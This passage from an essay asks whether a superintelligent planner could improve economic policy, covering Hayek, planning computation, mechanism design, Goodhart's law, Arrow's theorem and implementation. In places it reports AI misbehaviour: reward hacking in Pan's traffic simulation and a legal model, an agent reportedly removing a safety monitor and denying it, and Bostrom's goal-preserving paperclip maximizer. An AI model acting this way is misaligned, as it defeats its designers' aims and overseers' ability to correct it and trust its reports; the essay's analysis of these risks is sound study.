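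Juan Perdomo and colleagues studied the modern form of this problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). Companies and governments regularly retrain their prediction models on recent data that the models' earlier predictions have influenced. For instance, a lender that classes someone as a bad risk may charge a higher interest rate, which makes it harder for that person to repay. Perdomo and colleagues asked when repeated retraining settles on a stable model, meaning one that best fits the behaviour it brings about.

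They proved that it does under two main conditions. The penalty for errors must have a smooth bowl shape with a single lowest point, and people's behaviour must not shift too much when the predictions change. The limit on that shift depends on the shape of the bowl. With squared errors, as in the Brier score, the flu forecasts settle down if changing the announcement by 1,000 cases changes the outcome by less than 1,000. If the agency always announces the previous year's number, the announcements in the original example are 100,000, 75,000, 81,250 and 79,688, closing in on 80,000. If people reacted six times as strongly, and 80,000 were still the correct forecast, starting at 82,000 would give 77,000, 84,500, 73,250 and 90,125, with the error growing by half each time.

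Kydland and Prescott had found something similar in economic policy. They considered a government that estimates a model, chooses the best policy according to it, and re-estimates it after people have adapted. In most of their examples, the process settled on a policy that was not the best available. In others, it never settled, and trying to stabilize the economy made the economy less stable.

A superintelligence would have an advantage here. The agency in the unstable example fails because it keeps learning from past outcomes without understanding how its own announcements affect them. A forecaster who knew how people would react could announce 80,000 immediately. But reactions can be hard to separate from other changes. Helbing notes that Google Flu Trends, which estimated flu levels from web searches, predicted poorly partly because advertisements influenced what people searched for and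 Google kept changing its search algorithms.

### Knowledge that nobody has in one place

A planner also needs to know what people want and what they can do. In 1920, the economist Ludwig von Mises argued that nobody can allocate machines and materials sensibly without real markets for them. Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s, in what economists call the socialist calculation debate, that a socialist planning board could find the right prices by trial and error, raising the price of anything in short supply and lowering the price of anything left unsold.

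In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), Friedrich Hayek argued that economists who imagined a planner solving a large set of equations had assumed away the real problem, which is that no single mind ever has the numbers to put into them. Much useful knowledge concerns "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as which ship is about to sail half empty or which warehouse has surplus stock. This knowledge is scattered among millions of people, changes constantly and often loses its value before anyone could report it.

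Prices let people use this knowledge without anyone having to collect it. In Hayek's example, a source of tin disappears, the price rises, and users all over the world economize on tin without knowing why it has become scarce. Someone who knows that a particular workshop could use another metal can make the switch without having to explain the decision to a ministry.

Lange replied in *The Computer and the Market*, which appeared in 1967, two years after his death. He wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and described the market as a computing device from the pre-electronic age. He was responding to the difficulty of the calculation, not to Hayek's main point about where the numbers would come from.

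### How much computing would a planned economy need?

Lange was also too optimistic about the calculation. Cosma Shalizi's *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012) estimates how long it would take to compute the best plan for an economy like the Soviet Union's. It assumes that the planner already has perfect data and an agreed aim, and that doubling any output always takes twice the inputs. Under the best guarantee Shalizi knew of, the number of steps grows roughly as n³·⁵, where n is the number of quantities the planner has to set. A plan with a thousand times as many quantities therefore takes about 30 billion times as long.

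The Soviet economy of 1983 had about 12 million distinct products, down to particular types of ball bearing. Shalizi wrote that a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in a few minutes, then generously assumed it would take one second. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate quantity of each product for each place. With a thousand places, the calculation would take about a thousand years, even under the one-second assumption.

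Computers are now much faster. The American supercomputer El Capitan has performed about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second in a standard test. A good desktop computer of 2012 could manage about 10¹¹ at best, so El Capitan is some 18 million times faster. Applying that ratio to Shalizi's estimate gives these times:

| Places in the plan | Quantities to set | Desktop computer of 2012 | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|---|
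| 1 | 12 million | 1 second | less than a millionth of a second |
| 1,000 | 12 billion | 1,000 years | 30 minutes |
| 1,000,000 | 12 trillion | 32 trillion years | 1.8 million years |

Lange's "less than a second" is therefore realistic for an economy in which everything happens in one place. A plan for a thousand places, once impossible, is now perhaps feasible. The half-hour estimate assumes that El Capitan's processors could share the work perfectly, which they couldn't. It would also grow to a few days if the starting figure were a few minutes instead of one second. Shalizi adds that the plan must also distinguish many goods by date. Calculating a separate quantity for each week of the year would take a million times longer, turning the half-hour into 56 years.

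A better method would help more than a faster machine. In 2019, Michael Cohen, Yin Tat Lee and Zhao Song published an algorithm for such problems in which the number of steps grows roughly as n²·³⁸. If it took the same one second on 12 million quantities, El Capitan could finish the plan for a million places in about four months. Nobody has a practical version that fast. But Shalizi's formula gives only an upper limit on the steps needed for the hardest problems of this kind, and a planner might find a good plan without a guarantee that it was close to the best.

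Fixed costs make the problem harder. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk needs a plane and a crew however few passengers it carries, so a planner can't schedule half a flight. Nobody has a fast general method for solving problems with many all-or-nothing choices like this. Shalizi points out that fixed costs also undermine the proofs that markets reach the best outcome, so a planner could fall well short of the ideal and still do as well as a market.

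Few governments want to plan a whole economy, and many policies leave the detailed decisions to the people who have the relevant knowledge. Suppose two factories must together cut their pollution by 20 tonnes. One can do it for $20 a tonne and the other for $60, but the ministry doesn't know which is which. If it orders each to cut 10 tonnes, the total cost is $800. If it issues permits for the remaining pollution and lets the factories trade them, the cheaper factory can make the whole cut for $400 and sell its spare permits to the other. Any government can use this method, which reduces the advantage of a planner that could work out the factories' costs itself.

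### Reasons to mislead the planner

With only two factories, however, each has a reason to bluff about its costs to get a better price for the permits. Planners have the same problem whenever they ask people for information, and faster computers don't solve it. Fernández-Villaverde considers it the most serious obstacle to planning with AI.

His example is the yearly job of assigning courses to about 32 members of his economics department at the University of Pennsylvania. Each member submits preferences, and finding the best timetable takes a couple of hours with a spreadsheet. But members may misreport their preferences. He might not much mind teaching a large class on a new subject, and the students would benefit, but he would get nothing for the extra work. So he has a reason to ask for a small class on an old subject. If the department offered to pay more for unpopular courses, he could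 exaggerate his dislike of any course he thought his colleagues wanted to avoid. The timetable would then be optimized for misreported preferences.

Mechanism design is the branch of economics that looks for rules under which people do best by telling the truth. One example is a sealed-bid auction where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. Fernández-Villaverde concedes that some rule might work for his department too, but thinks it would be extraordinarily complicated and unlikely to work for larger problems. A superintelligence might be much better than people at finding such rules.

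Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that in some situations no such rule exists. Suppose a company wants to build on someone's land. The owner and the company each know what the land is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and either might value it more. A planner wants the land to change hands exactly when the company values it more. No rule can always achieve this if both parties act in their own interest, both are free to refuse, and nobody outside the deal puts in money.

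The size of the loss depends on the case. If each party's value is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100,000, the company values the plot more than the owner does half the time. Under the best possible rule, the plot changes hands only when the company values it at least $25,000 more, which happens 28% of the time. The rule still achieves about 84% of the possible gain, because the sales it prevents are the ones that would have gained the least. A subsidy could make those sales happen, but on average it would have to be as large as the entire gain from trade.

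The theorem applies to any planner who meets its conditions, including a superintelligence. It doesn't apply if a government forces the owner to sell, as many legally can, but the government may then take land from the person who values it most. A planner can also avoid the loss if it can establish that the plot is worth less than $40,000 to the owner and more than $60,000 to the company, because both would then accept a price of $50,000. Better prediction therefore reduces the loss, and removes it if the planner can rule out any overlap between the two ranges of possible values. The theorem also applies to markets, although the loss shrinks quickly as the number of buyers and sellers grows.

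### Can AI make local knowledge portable?

Daron Acemoglu (2023) suggested that AI may have fundamentally changed the debate that Hayek seemed to have won. Erik Brynjolfsson and Zoë Hitzig (2025) developed the idea in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, arguing that AI can turn much of what local people know into data that a headquarters can copy, and that it lets the headquarters process far more information at once. For example, a local shopkeeper might once have known better than any distant executive which customers were loyal to peppermint ice cream, but a retailer's computers can now work that out from its sales records.

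Their model compares a headquarters that controls everything with local managers who control their own sites. If knowledge can move freely and the sites are alike, central control is certain to be more efficient when:

λ > (N / K) × (1 + α × (N + 1) / (N − 1))

N is the number of sites, and K is the number whose information the headquarters can process. λ is the factor by which coordination by the headquarters multiplies the value of a manager's effort. α is the share of that effort's value that the manager could get without the headquarters. For example, if a chain has 100 cafés, α is 0.2, and the headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, coordination has to make a manager's effort about six times as valuable to guarantee that central control is better. If AI lets the headquarters keep track of all 100, an increase of just over 20% is enough.

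Brynjolfsson and Hitzig found early signs of this in retailing. In the 1980s, the cookie chain Mrs. Fields used a computer system to tell its shops when to mix dough, which varieties to bake and when to give away samples. From 1987, Walmart used a private satellite network to track sales in every store, and staff at headquarters decided what each store would stock.

These cases show that central planning can work inside a large company, but a company has information that the planner of a whole economy would lack. Walmart buys its goods at market prices, which reflect what thousands of suppliers know. As Shalizi points out, a company can also judge its plans by its profits. A ministry can also look up market prices, such as the price of concrete, but it has no profit figure to show whether a new school was worth building.

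Central control can also reduce the supply of knowledge. A café manager who owns the business has much more reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes than one who carries out instructions. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's own model includes this effect, and they warn that centralization could discourage people from investing in their skills. Fernández-Villaverde adds that entrepreneurs create new knowledge. A planner can't be certain from data about existing products whether people will want something that nobody has yet offered them.

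Other economists accept that AI makes planning easier but think Hayek's conclusion still holds. Heng-fu Zou, in *AI, Central Planning, and Hayek's Knowledge Problem*, grants that AI strengthens the case for some kinds of planning, such as logistics. Sinclair Davidson accepts that AI can ease the limits on time and attention that Herbert Simon described, but denies that this makes central planning viable. According to a *Wall Street Journal* report, the AI company Thinking Machines similarly wrote in 2026 that planning fails because useful knowledge is "tacit, local, fleeting, and held privately", not for lack of intelligence. DBx (2026), who quotes the report on the blog Cafe Hayek, comments that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can.

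The comparison with an abacus goes too far, since an abacus could not have worked out what each Walmart store should stock. AI has already reduced one part of Hayek's problem, recording and moving knowledge, and will probably reduce it further. It has helped less with knowledge that people have reason to hide, or that they acquire only by making their own decisions. A superintelligence could infer some hidden knowledge from people's behavior, but only by watching them closely, and people who know they are being watched may behave differently.

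### When citizens and rivals have AI too

Most of these arguments involve one capable planner and a population of ordinary people. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, a reply to Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, Avi Goldfarb doubts that AI will be so unevenly spread. He notes that 40% of American adults under 65 were already using generative AI by late 2024. Headquarters also have hard-to-copy knowledge, such as about marketing and supply chains, and AI can pass it outwards as easily as it passes local knowledge inwards. A restaurant owner with a capable AI system could forecast demand as well as a large chain does, and might no longer need to belong to one. Goldfarb doesn't claim that this would always be an improvement, since wider access to AI would also spread the means to carry out cyberattacks.

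Capable AI advisers would make the public more like the people in Kydland and Prescott's model, who form well-informed expectations about policy. In 1977, Kydland and Prescott admitted that economists still disagreed about whether real people do this. Someone who never reads about monetary policy may take years to notice that a central bank has broken a promise, but an AI adviser could point it out the same day and suggest asking for higher wages. Policies that depend on surprising people would stop working sooner, and a planner that could bind itself to its promises would gain more from doing so.

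Advisers could also make reactions harder to predict. If millions of people consult the same few AI systems, they may all change course at once, as the public did in the flu example that had no correct forecast. Stronger and faster reactions also make a planner that keeps retraining on recent data more likely to overshoot. On the other hand, advisers could explain a complicated rule to the people it affects and check whether the government was following it. A planner could then make credible promises that were more complicated than the simple ones Kydland and Prescott recommended.

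A superintelligence could outperform human planners by a wide margin without producing better results than people are used to, because the people subject to its plans could use AI too. A company's AI system could search millions of ways of arranging its accounts for the one that minimizes its tax under a new law. The government's system could run the same search before the law passed and close the gaps it found, but it would have to find nearly all of them, while the company needs only one. If the two systems were about equally capable, the new tax might raise no more than taxes do today. A finance ministry without such a system would do much worse, because its staff would have to draft the law unaided.

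## What if the aims are misstated or disputed?

Bostrom claimed only that a superintelligence would be better at finding means to "given aims". That skill doesn't supply the aims. If an AI system closed every gap in a new tax law, for example, the finance ministry would still have to decide what the tax was for. The people who set the aims may state them badly or disagree about what they should be.

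A badly stated aim can do more damage as the planner gets better. Suppose a city tells its planner only to prevent as many road deaths as possible. Residents also care about their homes and about getting around, and the table expresses losses to either as an equivalent number of deaths.

| Options the planner thinks of | What it picks | Deaths prevented a year | Losses the aim leaves out | True value |
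|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower speed limits | Lower speed limits | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| The same, plus rebuilt junctions | Rebuilt junctions | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| The same, plus a ban on private cars | Ban on private cars | 30 | 60 | −30 |

Each improvement in the planner's search produces a better plan by the city's stated aim and a worse one for the residents.

Something similar has happened in experiments. *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries* (2023) quotes a finding by Alexander Pan and colleagues that more capable agents often achieved "higher proxy reward and lower true reward" than less capable ones. In one of Pan's simulations, an AI system controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded high average speed. Larger models learned to stop their own cars on the slip road, which let the motorway traffic go faster but made the average journey much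 longer.

### A target that leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete target is certain to end badly. In their model, people want more of several features of the world, but limited resources force trade-offs. The planner's target counts only some of those features.

Suppose an eye clinic has 10 hours of doctors' time a day. It spends x hours on new patients and y hours on follow-up appointments, so x + y = 10. The true value of its work is:

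ln x + ln y

The logarithms mean that each extra hour on either kind of appointment is worth less than the one before. The clinic starts with x = 2, and its planner gets a target that counts only x.

| New patients (x), which is also the target score | Follow-ups (y) | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

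Moving from x = 2 to x = 5 helps because the clinic was neglecting new patients, but every further increase does harm. Beyond x = 8 the clinic is worse off than when it started, and as y approaches zero, true utility falls without bound. The target score does not reflect these losses. Between the last two rows it rises by 1%, while true utility falls by 4.6.

The theorem generalizes the example. Let s be a state of the world and U(s) its true utility, and let C(s) ≤ 0 mean that resources allow it. The main condition is that, for every utility level u, this set is compact, meaning closed and bounded:

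{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

Compactness means, loosely, that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it impossible or bad. When that holds, then for any level of utility, however low, a planner that fully optimizes an incomplete target will end up at or below that level if some feature the target omits can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that without compactness some incomplete targets need not end badly. If every hour at the clinic were worth the same, so that utility was x + y, the planner could keep moving hours to new patients without doing harm.

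Governments can use laws and budgets to limit how far a planner cuts a feature that its target omits. If a rule guarantees three hours for follow-ups, the planner stops at x = 7 with a utility of 3.04, which is still better than the starting point. If the rule guarantees only one hour, the planner ends with a utility of 2.20. But a government can protect only the things it has thought of. Extra resources don't solve the problem either, because a planner with this target would cut follow-ups to the minimum even if the clinic had 1,000 hours a day.

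Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that two remedies work in their model. If the planner must leave every omitted feature as it found it, any gain on the target is a real gain. Alternatively, people can keep revising the target so that it counts whatever they currently value most at the margin. At the clinic, they would let the planner increase x to 5 and then tell it to stop. Revision works only if the planner doesn't waste resources, doesn't interfere with the revisions, and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. Suppose the clinic reviews its target once a year. A committee that shifts one hour a year towards new patients reaches the best split after three years, and the clinic can stop it there at the next review, but a planner that goes from x = 2 to x = 9.999 between two reviews has done all the damage by the time of the second.

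In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study planners with a fixed target that scores only outcomes. They give conditions under which a sufficiently capable planner causes a catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Under these conditions, an incompetent planner is safe. A robot that moves at random falls over, and a coding agent that acted at random on an electricity grid's software would struggle to get a single change accepted. Limiting the planner's abilities by the right amount avoids the catastrophe and still produces something valuable, just as the clinic would do best with a planner that could get no further than x = 5.

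Their planner has an accurate model of its environment and always picks the plan that scores best on a fixed target. The result is therefore a strong reason not to build a superintelligence that way, but it doesn't show that every superintelligence would be like that.

### Goodhart's law at an eye hospital

Economists knew about this problem long before language models existed. Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed in 1975 that statistical patterns tend to break down when a government relies on them for control. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives Goodhart's law in its usual wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

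A real case from England's health service closely resembles the clinic. In the early 2000s, the government set maximum waiting times for new outpatient appointments so that patients would be treated in time. Bristol Eye Hospital met its target by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. In *What's Measured Is What Matters* (2006), Gwyn Bevan and Christopher Hood report that 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result.

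Targets don't always backfire. A 2010 study by Carol Propper and colleagues compared England with Scotland and found that England's targets had cut hospital waiting times without taking effort away from less closely monitored care or harming patients' health. In terms of the clinic example, England as a whole may have been moving from x = 2 towards x = 5, while the hospital in Bristol had gone well past x = 5.

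How hard a planner can safely optimize a measure depends on the kind of errors it contains. Suppose a government scores a million draft bills and adopts the one with the highest score. If the bills differ enormously in merit and the scoring errors are modest, the winner is probably very good. But if a few bills have loopholes that hugely inflate their scores, the winner is probably one of those. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously*, optimization stays useful when extreme merit is more common than extreme error. As extreme errors become more common, further optimization becomes useless and eventually harmful. A stronger planner can search more bills and find more of the extremes, so its results depend more heavily on whether extreme merit or extreme error is more common.

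AI developers face the same problem when they train a model on a score that stands in for what they want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of such failures, reports that high scores go with real quality early in training, but strong optimization then pushes the model towards unusual answers that the scoring system has rarely encountered and scores inaccurately. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal-reasoning model that learned to use more citations and jargon and to avoid committing to an answer. Its accuracy fell because it often gave no usable answer. It was no less accurate than before on the few questions it did answer, so it had probably kept its ability but learned the wrong aim.

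### When people want different things

Even a planner that understood everyone's wishes perfectly would have to combine them somehow. Suppose a city has three equally large groups of voters:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Rebuild junctions | Lower speed limits | Do nothing |
| B | Lower speed limits | Do nothing | Rebuild junctions |
| C | Do nothing | Rebuild junctions | Lower speed limits |

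Two-thirds of voters prefer rebuilding junctions to speed limits, two-thirds prefer speed limits to doing nothing, and two-thirds prefer doing nothing to rebuilding junctions. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the result. If the council first votes between junctions and speed limits and then compares the winner with doing nothing, it does nothing. If it first votes between speed limits and doing nothing, and then compares the winner with junctions, it rebuilds the junctions.

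The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951) that no rule fully solves this problem. Suppose a rule must turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent ranking for society. With a finite number of people, no rule can do this and also meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers A to B, society ranks A above B.
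- Society's ranking of A and B depends only on how each person ranks A against B, whatever they think of C.
- There is no dictator, meaning one person whose preferences society always follows.

Points systems, for example, break the condition about C. Suppose voters give two points to their first choice and one to their second. Three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, so B beats A by seven points to six. If those two people change their ranking to B, A, C, A beats B by eight points to seven, even though nobody has changed which of A and B they prefer.

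The theorem applies to a superintelligence too, because no amount of intelligence can find a rule that doesn't exist. But many real disputes don't produce circular majority preferences. If a city is choosing a speed limit of 20, 30 or 40 miles an hour, and people like each option less the further it is from their favourite, majority voting works well. Arrow's theorem also covers only rules based on rankings. A planner that knew how strongly people felt could add up their gains and losses, and a superintelligence might measure those feelings much better than a pollster can. But someone would still have to decide how much one person's gain should count against another's loss.

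### Choices that forecasts don't settle

Two people can agree on every forecast and still want different policies. Suppose a government can raise the incomes of 1,000 households earning $10,000 a year by $1,000 each, or those of 1,000 households earning $50,000 by $1,500 each. The second policy adds more income in total. But if utility is the logarithm of income, the first does about three times as much good, because it raises each household's income by 10% rather than 3%. The researchers who had AI design tax schedules made this kind of judgement themselves when they chose the score.

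People also differ over risk. One health programme is certain to save 100 lives. Another has a 50% chance of saving 220 and otherwise saves nobody. The risky programme saves more lives in expectation (110), but plenty of people would choose the certain one, and they needn't have made a forecasting error.

Policies that affect future people raise another dispute. Economists often reduce the weight of later costs and benefits by a yearly rate r:

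r = δ + ηg

Here g is the growth rate of consumption, η reflects how much less an extra dollar matters to people as they get richer, and δ is how much less a benefit counts simply because it comes later. If g is 2% and η is 1, a harm of $1 million in 100 years counts as about $125,000 today when δ is 0.1%, but only about $7,600 when δ is 3%. A superintelligence could improve the forecast of g, but better forecasting can't show how much people today ought to care about their descendants, or whether a policy is an improvement if it leads to more people being born, each slightly worse off.

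Bostrom's claim about ethical questions applies to these disputes only where they have correct answers, and philosophers disagree about how many do. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), which explains the company's public document on how it wants its models to behave, argues that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. It adds that models often face questions with no single answer that everyone can accept.

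Disputes about values matter less when people with different values have reason to support the same policy. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) look for changes that almost anyone would have reason to support if superintelligence were on its way, such as more work on preventing AI from causing a catastrophe. They don't take sides on whether economic equality should be a central aim.

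In his 2003 paper, Bostrom also suggested that if a superintelligence's benefits were vast enough, how they were divided would matter less, since even a tiny share would guarantee a very long and very good life. That might make disputes about money much less heated, but it would help less with disputes about things that growth can't multiply, such as political power or land by a particular beach.

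### Objecting to the means

People care about a government's methods as well as its results. Suppose a city could vaccinate 90% of its residents by answering their questions honestly, by inventing deaths among the unvaccinated, or by having police officers hold people down. Even if each method prevented the same number of infections, most people would object to the lies and the force.

Many people see honesty and bodily freedom as limits on what a government may do, whatever it is trying to achieve. A planner that treats every lie as a harm and subtracts it from the value of the outcome may not capture this view. The philosopher Robert Nozick pointed out in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that someone who only wants to minimize violations of rights would commit one violation to prevent two others.

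Unfair or dishonest methods can also spoil a policy's results. The psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents for *Why People Obey the Law* (1990) and found that their willingness to obey the law depended heavily on whether they thought the police and courts treated people fairly. A planner that looked far enough ahead would consider how its methods might reduce trust. But a planner that was good enough at hiding its lies would have less reason to avoid lying.

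The danger that Marklund and colleagues describe comes from judging a system by the outcomes it produces. Designers can instead judge its actions directly, for example by training it to imitate people. But a system trained only to imitate people can't do much that people don't already know how to do. Rewarding outcomes avoids this limit, because a designer can reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

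A government would probably want to set an aim and forbid some ways of reaching it. Forbidding some plans can't raise the best available score on the aim, but it may lower that score less for a superintelligence than for a human planner, because a superintelligence can think of more alternatives. GPT-6 Astra's apparently honest win in the vending-machine test is a small example.

### Could the planner work out what we want?

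Many of these failures come from taking an instruction too literally. Bostrom proposed avoiding this by asking the superintelligence to estimate how people would judge the possible outcomes "if we had thought about them for a very long time", with better memories and more intelligence. People could also ask it to help work out what they had really meant by a request. They then wouldn't need to describe their aims completely.

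This reply is strong because it turns much of the problem of stating aims into one of prediction, which a superintelligence would be good at. Anyone who understood why England wanted shorter waiting times would have known that it didn't want patients to go blind while waiting for follow-ups.

A planner that wants to serve people but is unsure what they value also has a reason to ask them. Suppose the city's planner thinks residents are equally likely to consider losing a row of homes as bad as three deaths a year or not to mind at all. Rebuilding the junctions is then worth 7 or 10, or 8.5 on average, while lower speed limits are worth 8, so the planner would rebuild. If it asks first, it can rebuild if residents don't mind (worth 10) and lower the speed limits if they do (worth 8), which averages 9. I. J. Good's theorem about free information applies here too, to people's values instead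 of to traffic.

However, a system can understand what people want without caring about it. A con artist, for example, may understand a widow's hopes better than her children do. Bostrom himself thought a superintelligence could have the sole goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and that it would resist any attempt to change that goal. Such a system could perfectly describe what people want and still pursue only its own goal.

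For this reason, Bostrom called the choice of a superintelligence's top goal "of the utmost importance". He argued that a system with a friendly goal would keep it, because becoming unfriendly would make the goal harder to achieve. By the same reasoning, a system would also keep a faulty goal, and many takeover scenarios start from this premise.

Designers therefore still have to give the system at least one aim, to act on people's considered wishes, and they could get that wrong too. A system rewarded whenever people approve of its account of their wishes may learn to produce accounts that people approve of rather than accurate ones.

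People might still want different things after reflection. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should act on what people would want after reflection, but only where those wishes agree. Nobody knows how much they would agree on. Philosophers have probably thought about ethics for longer than most people, yet a 2020 survey by David Bourget and David Chalmers found them divided roughly evenly between theories based on consequences, duties and good character.

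Philosophers have ordinary memories and lifespans, so this is only weak evidence about much longer and better reflection. More thought might remove disagreements that rest on mistakes, but people who start with different convictions could also move further apart as they work out what those convictions imply. A person's conclusions might also depend on the order in which they heard the arguments, in which case the system would have to choose the order. If people's rankings still differed after reflection, Arrow's theorem would apply to the new rankings too.

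### Do today's models follow people's intentions?

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026, partly to deal with situations that instructions don't cover. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement in those situations while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. The Spec now has five main values. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company treats faithfulness to human intent as the foundation for the other four, which are minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

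The new Spec adopts only part of what Bostrom suggested. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage warning that a model that takes instructions only literally fails in the cases people didn't foresee, where they most need its help. But the passage also objects to a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. For example, a model may point out that a user could regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". On the same principle, an AI system could tell voters what they would probably think of a pension reform after studying it for a year, but the government would still have to ask them.

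OpenAI doesn't want its models to pursue the good of humanity on their own initiative either. It argues that if it trained them to choose which instructions to obey based on the company's view of what is good for society, it would be settling moral questions for a great many people.

Models don't always follow the Spec. Constantin reports that OpenAI admitted its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec, a week after saying that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. OpenAI had explained in March that training can lag behind changes to the Spec, can accidentally teach the wrong behaviour, and can never cover every situation. A model can also behave well in training for reasons that lead it to behave badly elsewhere. In September 2026, Anthropic concluded that several of its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly in narrow pursuit of their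 tasks.

In OpenAI's tests, newer models followed the Spec better than older ones, and the company attributes only a small part of the difference to judging old models by new rules. But the tests try to cover as much of the Spec as possible with a small number of examples, so they are weak evidence of how a model would behave while running a programme for a year.

Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and don't show a model what to do in difficult cases. Policy design has many such cases. For example, a model that handles angry emails well may be unable to infer whether a health minister who asks for shorter waits would accept slightly worse care for existing patients, and the minister may not have decided.

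## Would superior planning lead to better policy or to loss of control?

A health minister with clear aims and an excellent plan still needs a parliament to pass it, a treasury to pay for it and hospitals to carry it out. If policies fail mainly because governments lack power, consent or competent execution, advice from a superintelligence would change little. But if the superintelligence could get past those obstacles by itself, its planning ability would be dangerous, because the same obstacles stop people from seizing power.

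Economists have simple formulas for two inputs that need each other. Let S be skill at planning and P be the power to act on a plan, including votes, money and staff. Suppose the result is:

2 × S × P / (S + P)

If S and P are both 1, the result is 1. Raising S to 10 while P stays at 1 gives about 1.8, and no amount of skill can push the result above 2. But if skill also brings power, so that both rise to 10, the result is 10.

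### When good advice backfires

Sound economic advice can have terrible political results. In *Economics versus Politics*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2013) argue that a political settlement may depend on an inefficient policy and can collapse when that policy is removed. In Ghana, the government kept the currency overvalued, which favoured city dwellers whose support it needed. By 1971 the country was short of foreign exchange, and Prime Minister Kofi Busia agreed with the International Monetary Fund to devalue by 44%. Riots followed, soldiers overthrew Busia two weeks later, and the new rulers immediately reversed the devaluation.

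Acemoglu and Robinson say that an adviser should try to maximize welfare over two periods:

W₁(x) + W₂(ξ(π(x)))

Here x is today's policy, π(x) is the balance of political power it produces, and ξ gives the policy later politicians will choose under that balance. W₁ and W₂ are welfare now and later. Ordinary economic advice is based only on W₁.

American banking shows why W₂ matters. Lifting old restrictions on banks made economic sense, but it also made a powerful industry stronger. Financial companies' profits rose by 800% between 1980 and 2005, against 250% for other companies, and their political donations grew from $61 million in 1990 to $260 million in 2006. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that this influence helped keep regulation weak before the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008. As an invented example, suppose deregulation is worth 10 today but raises the chance that banks will block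 a future rule worth 30 from 20% to 60%. The expected loss is 0.4 × 30 = 12, which is more than the 10 gained.

A superintelligent adviser could take these political effects into account, so many such mistakes look avoidable, but the effects can be very hard to foresee. After prospectors found gold in the Australian colony of Victoria in 1851, the authorities let anyone dig for a monthly fee. The diggers resented the fee, organized and rebelled, and won the right to vote. In 1856 Victoria's legislature introduced the secret ballot by 33 votes to 25. All eight of the diggers' representatives voted for it, and without them the result would have been a tie. Sierra Leone gave one company almost exclusive rights to its diamonds, which was probably the more efficient way to mine them, and no comparable democratic movement grew out of the mines. An adviser comparing the two systems in 1851 would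 have needed to predict these political effects as well as how much gold each system would produce.

Acemoglu and Robinson present their cases as illustrations, so we can't tell from them how often good economic policy has bad political consequences. Predicting the political reaction does not always help either. With a perfect forecast, Busia would have known the coup was coming, but he would still have needed a policy that both fixed the economy and kept him in office. A better planner might have found one, such as a slower devaluation with payments to city workers. If no such policy existed, the planner could only have told him that.

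### Seventy agreements

Policies also fail when nobody opposes them. In the late 1960s the American government tried to reduce unemployment among minorities in Oakland, California, by paying for public works and lending to businesses. In *Implementation* (1973), Jeffrey Pressman and Aaron Wildavsky blamed what went wrong on "the complexity of joint action". *Public Policy Implementation Modeling* notes that researchers often cite their book as the founding work on how governments carry out policy. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a retrospective on the book, they told readers to expect frequent problems and only rare successes.

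Pressman and Wildavsky counted 70 separate agreements that the programme needed. If these are independent, their chances multiply, as they do for the steps of an AI agent's plan:

| Chance of each agreement | Chance of all 70 |
|---|---|
| 80% | about 1 in 6 million |
| 95% | 3% |
| 99% | 49% |

A programme can fail even when nearly everyone is willing. However, the calculation assumes that one refusal ends everything, and later work on the same model produced much more hopeful results by letting officials persist or bundle approvals. If each agreement has a 95% chance and officials can ask a second time after a refusal, with the same chance of success, the chance of getting all 70 rises to 84%. If they can instead bundle the approvals into ten deals, each with a 95% chance, the chance of getting them all rises to 60%.

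A superintelligence would probably be good at finding such shortcuts. It could draft all 70 requests in an afternoon, work out which refusals were likely and redesign the programme to need fewer signatures. This is the strongest reason to think that a better planner would help even with no extra power. But it couldn't sign on anyone's behalf, which is a reason to expect the help to be limited.

### Where more intelligence stops helping

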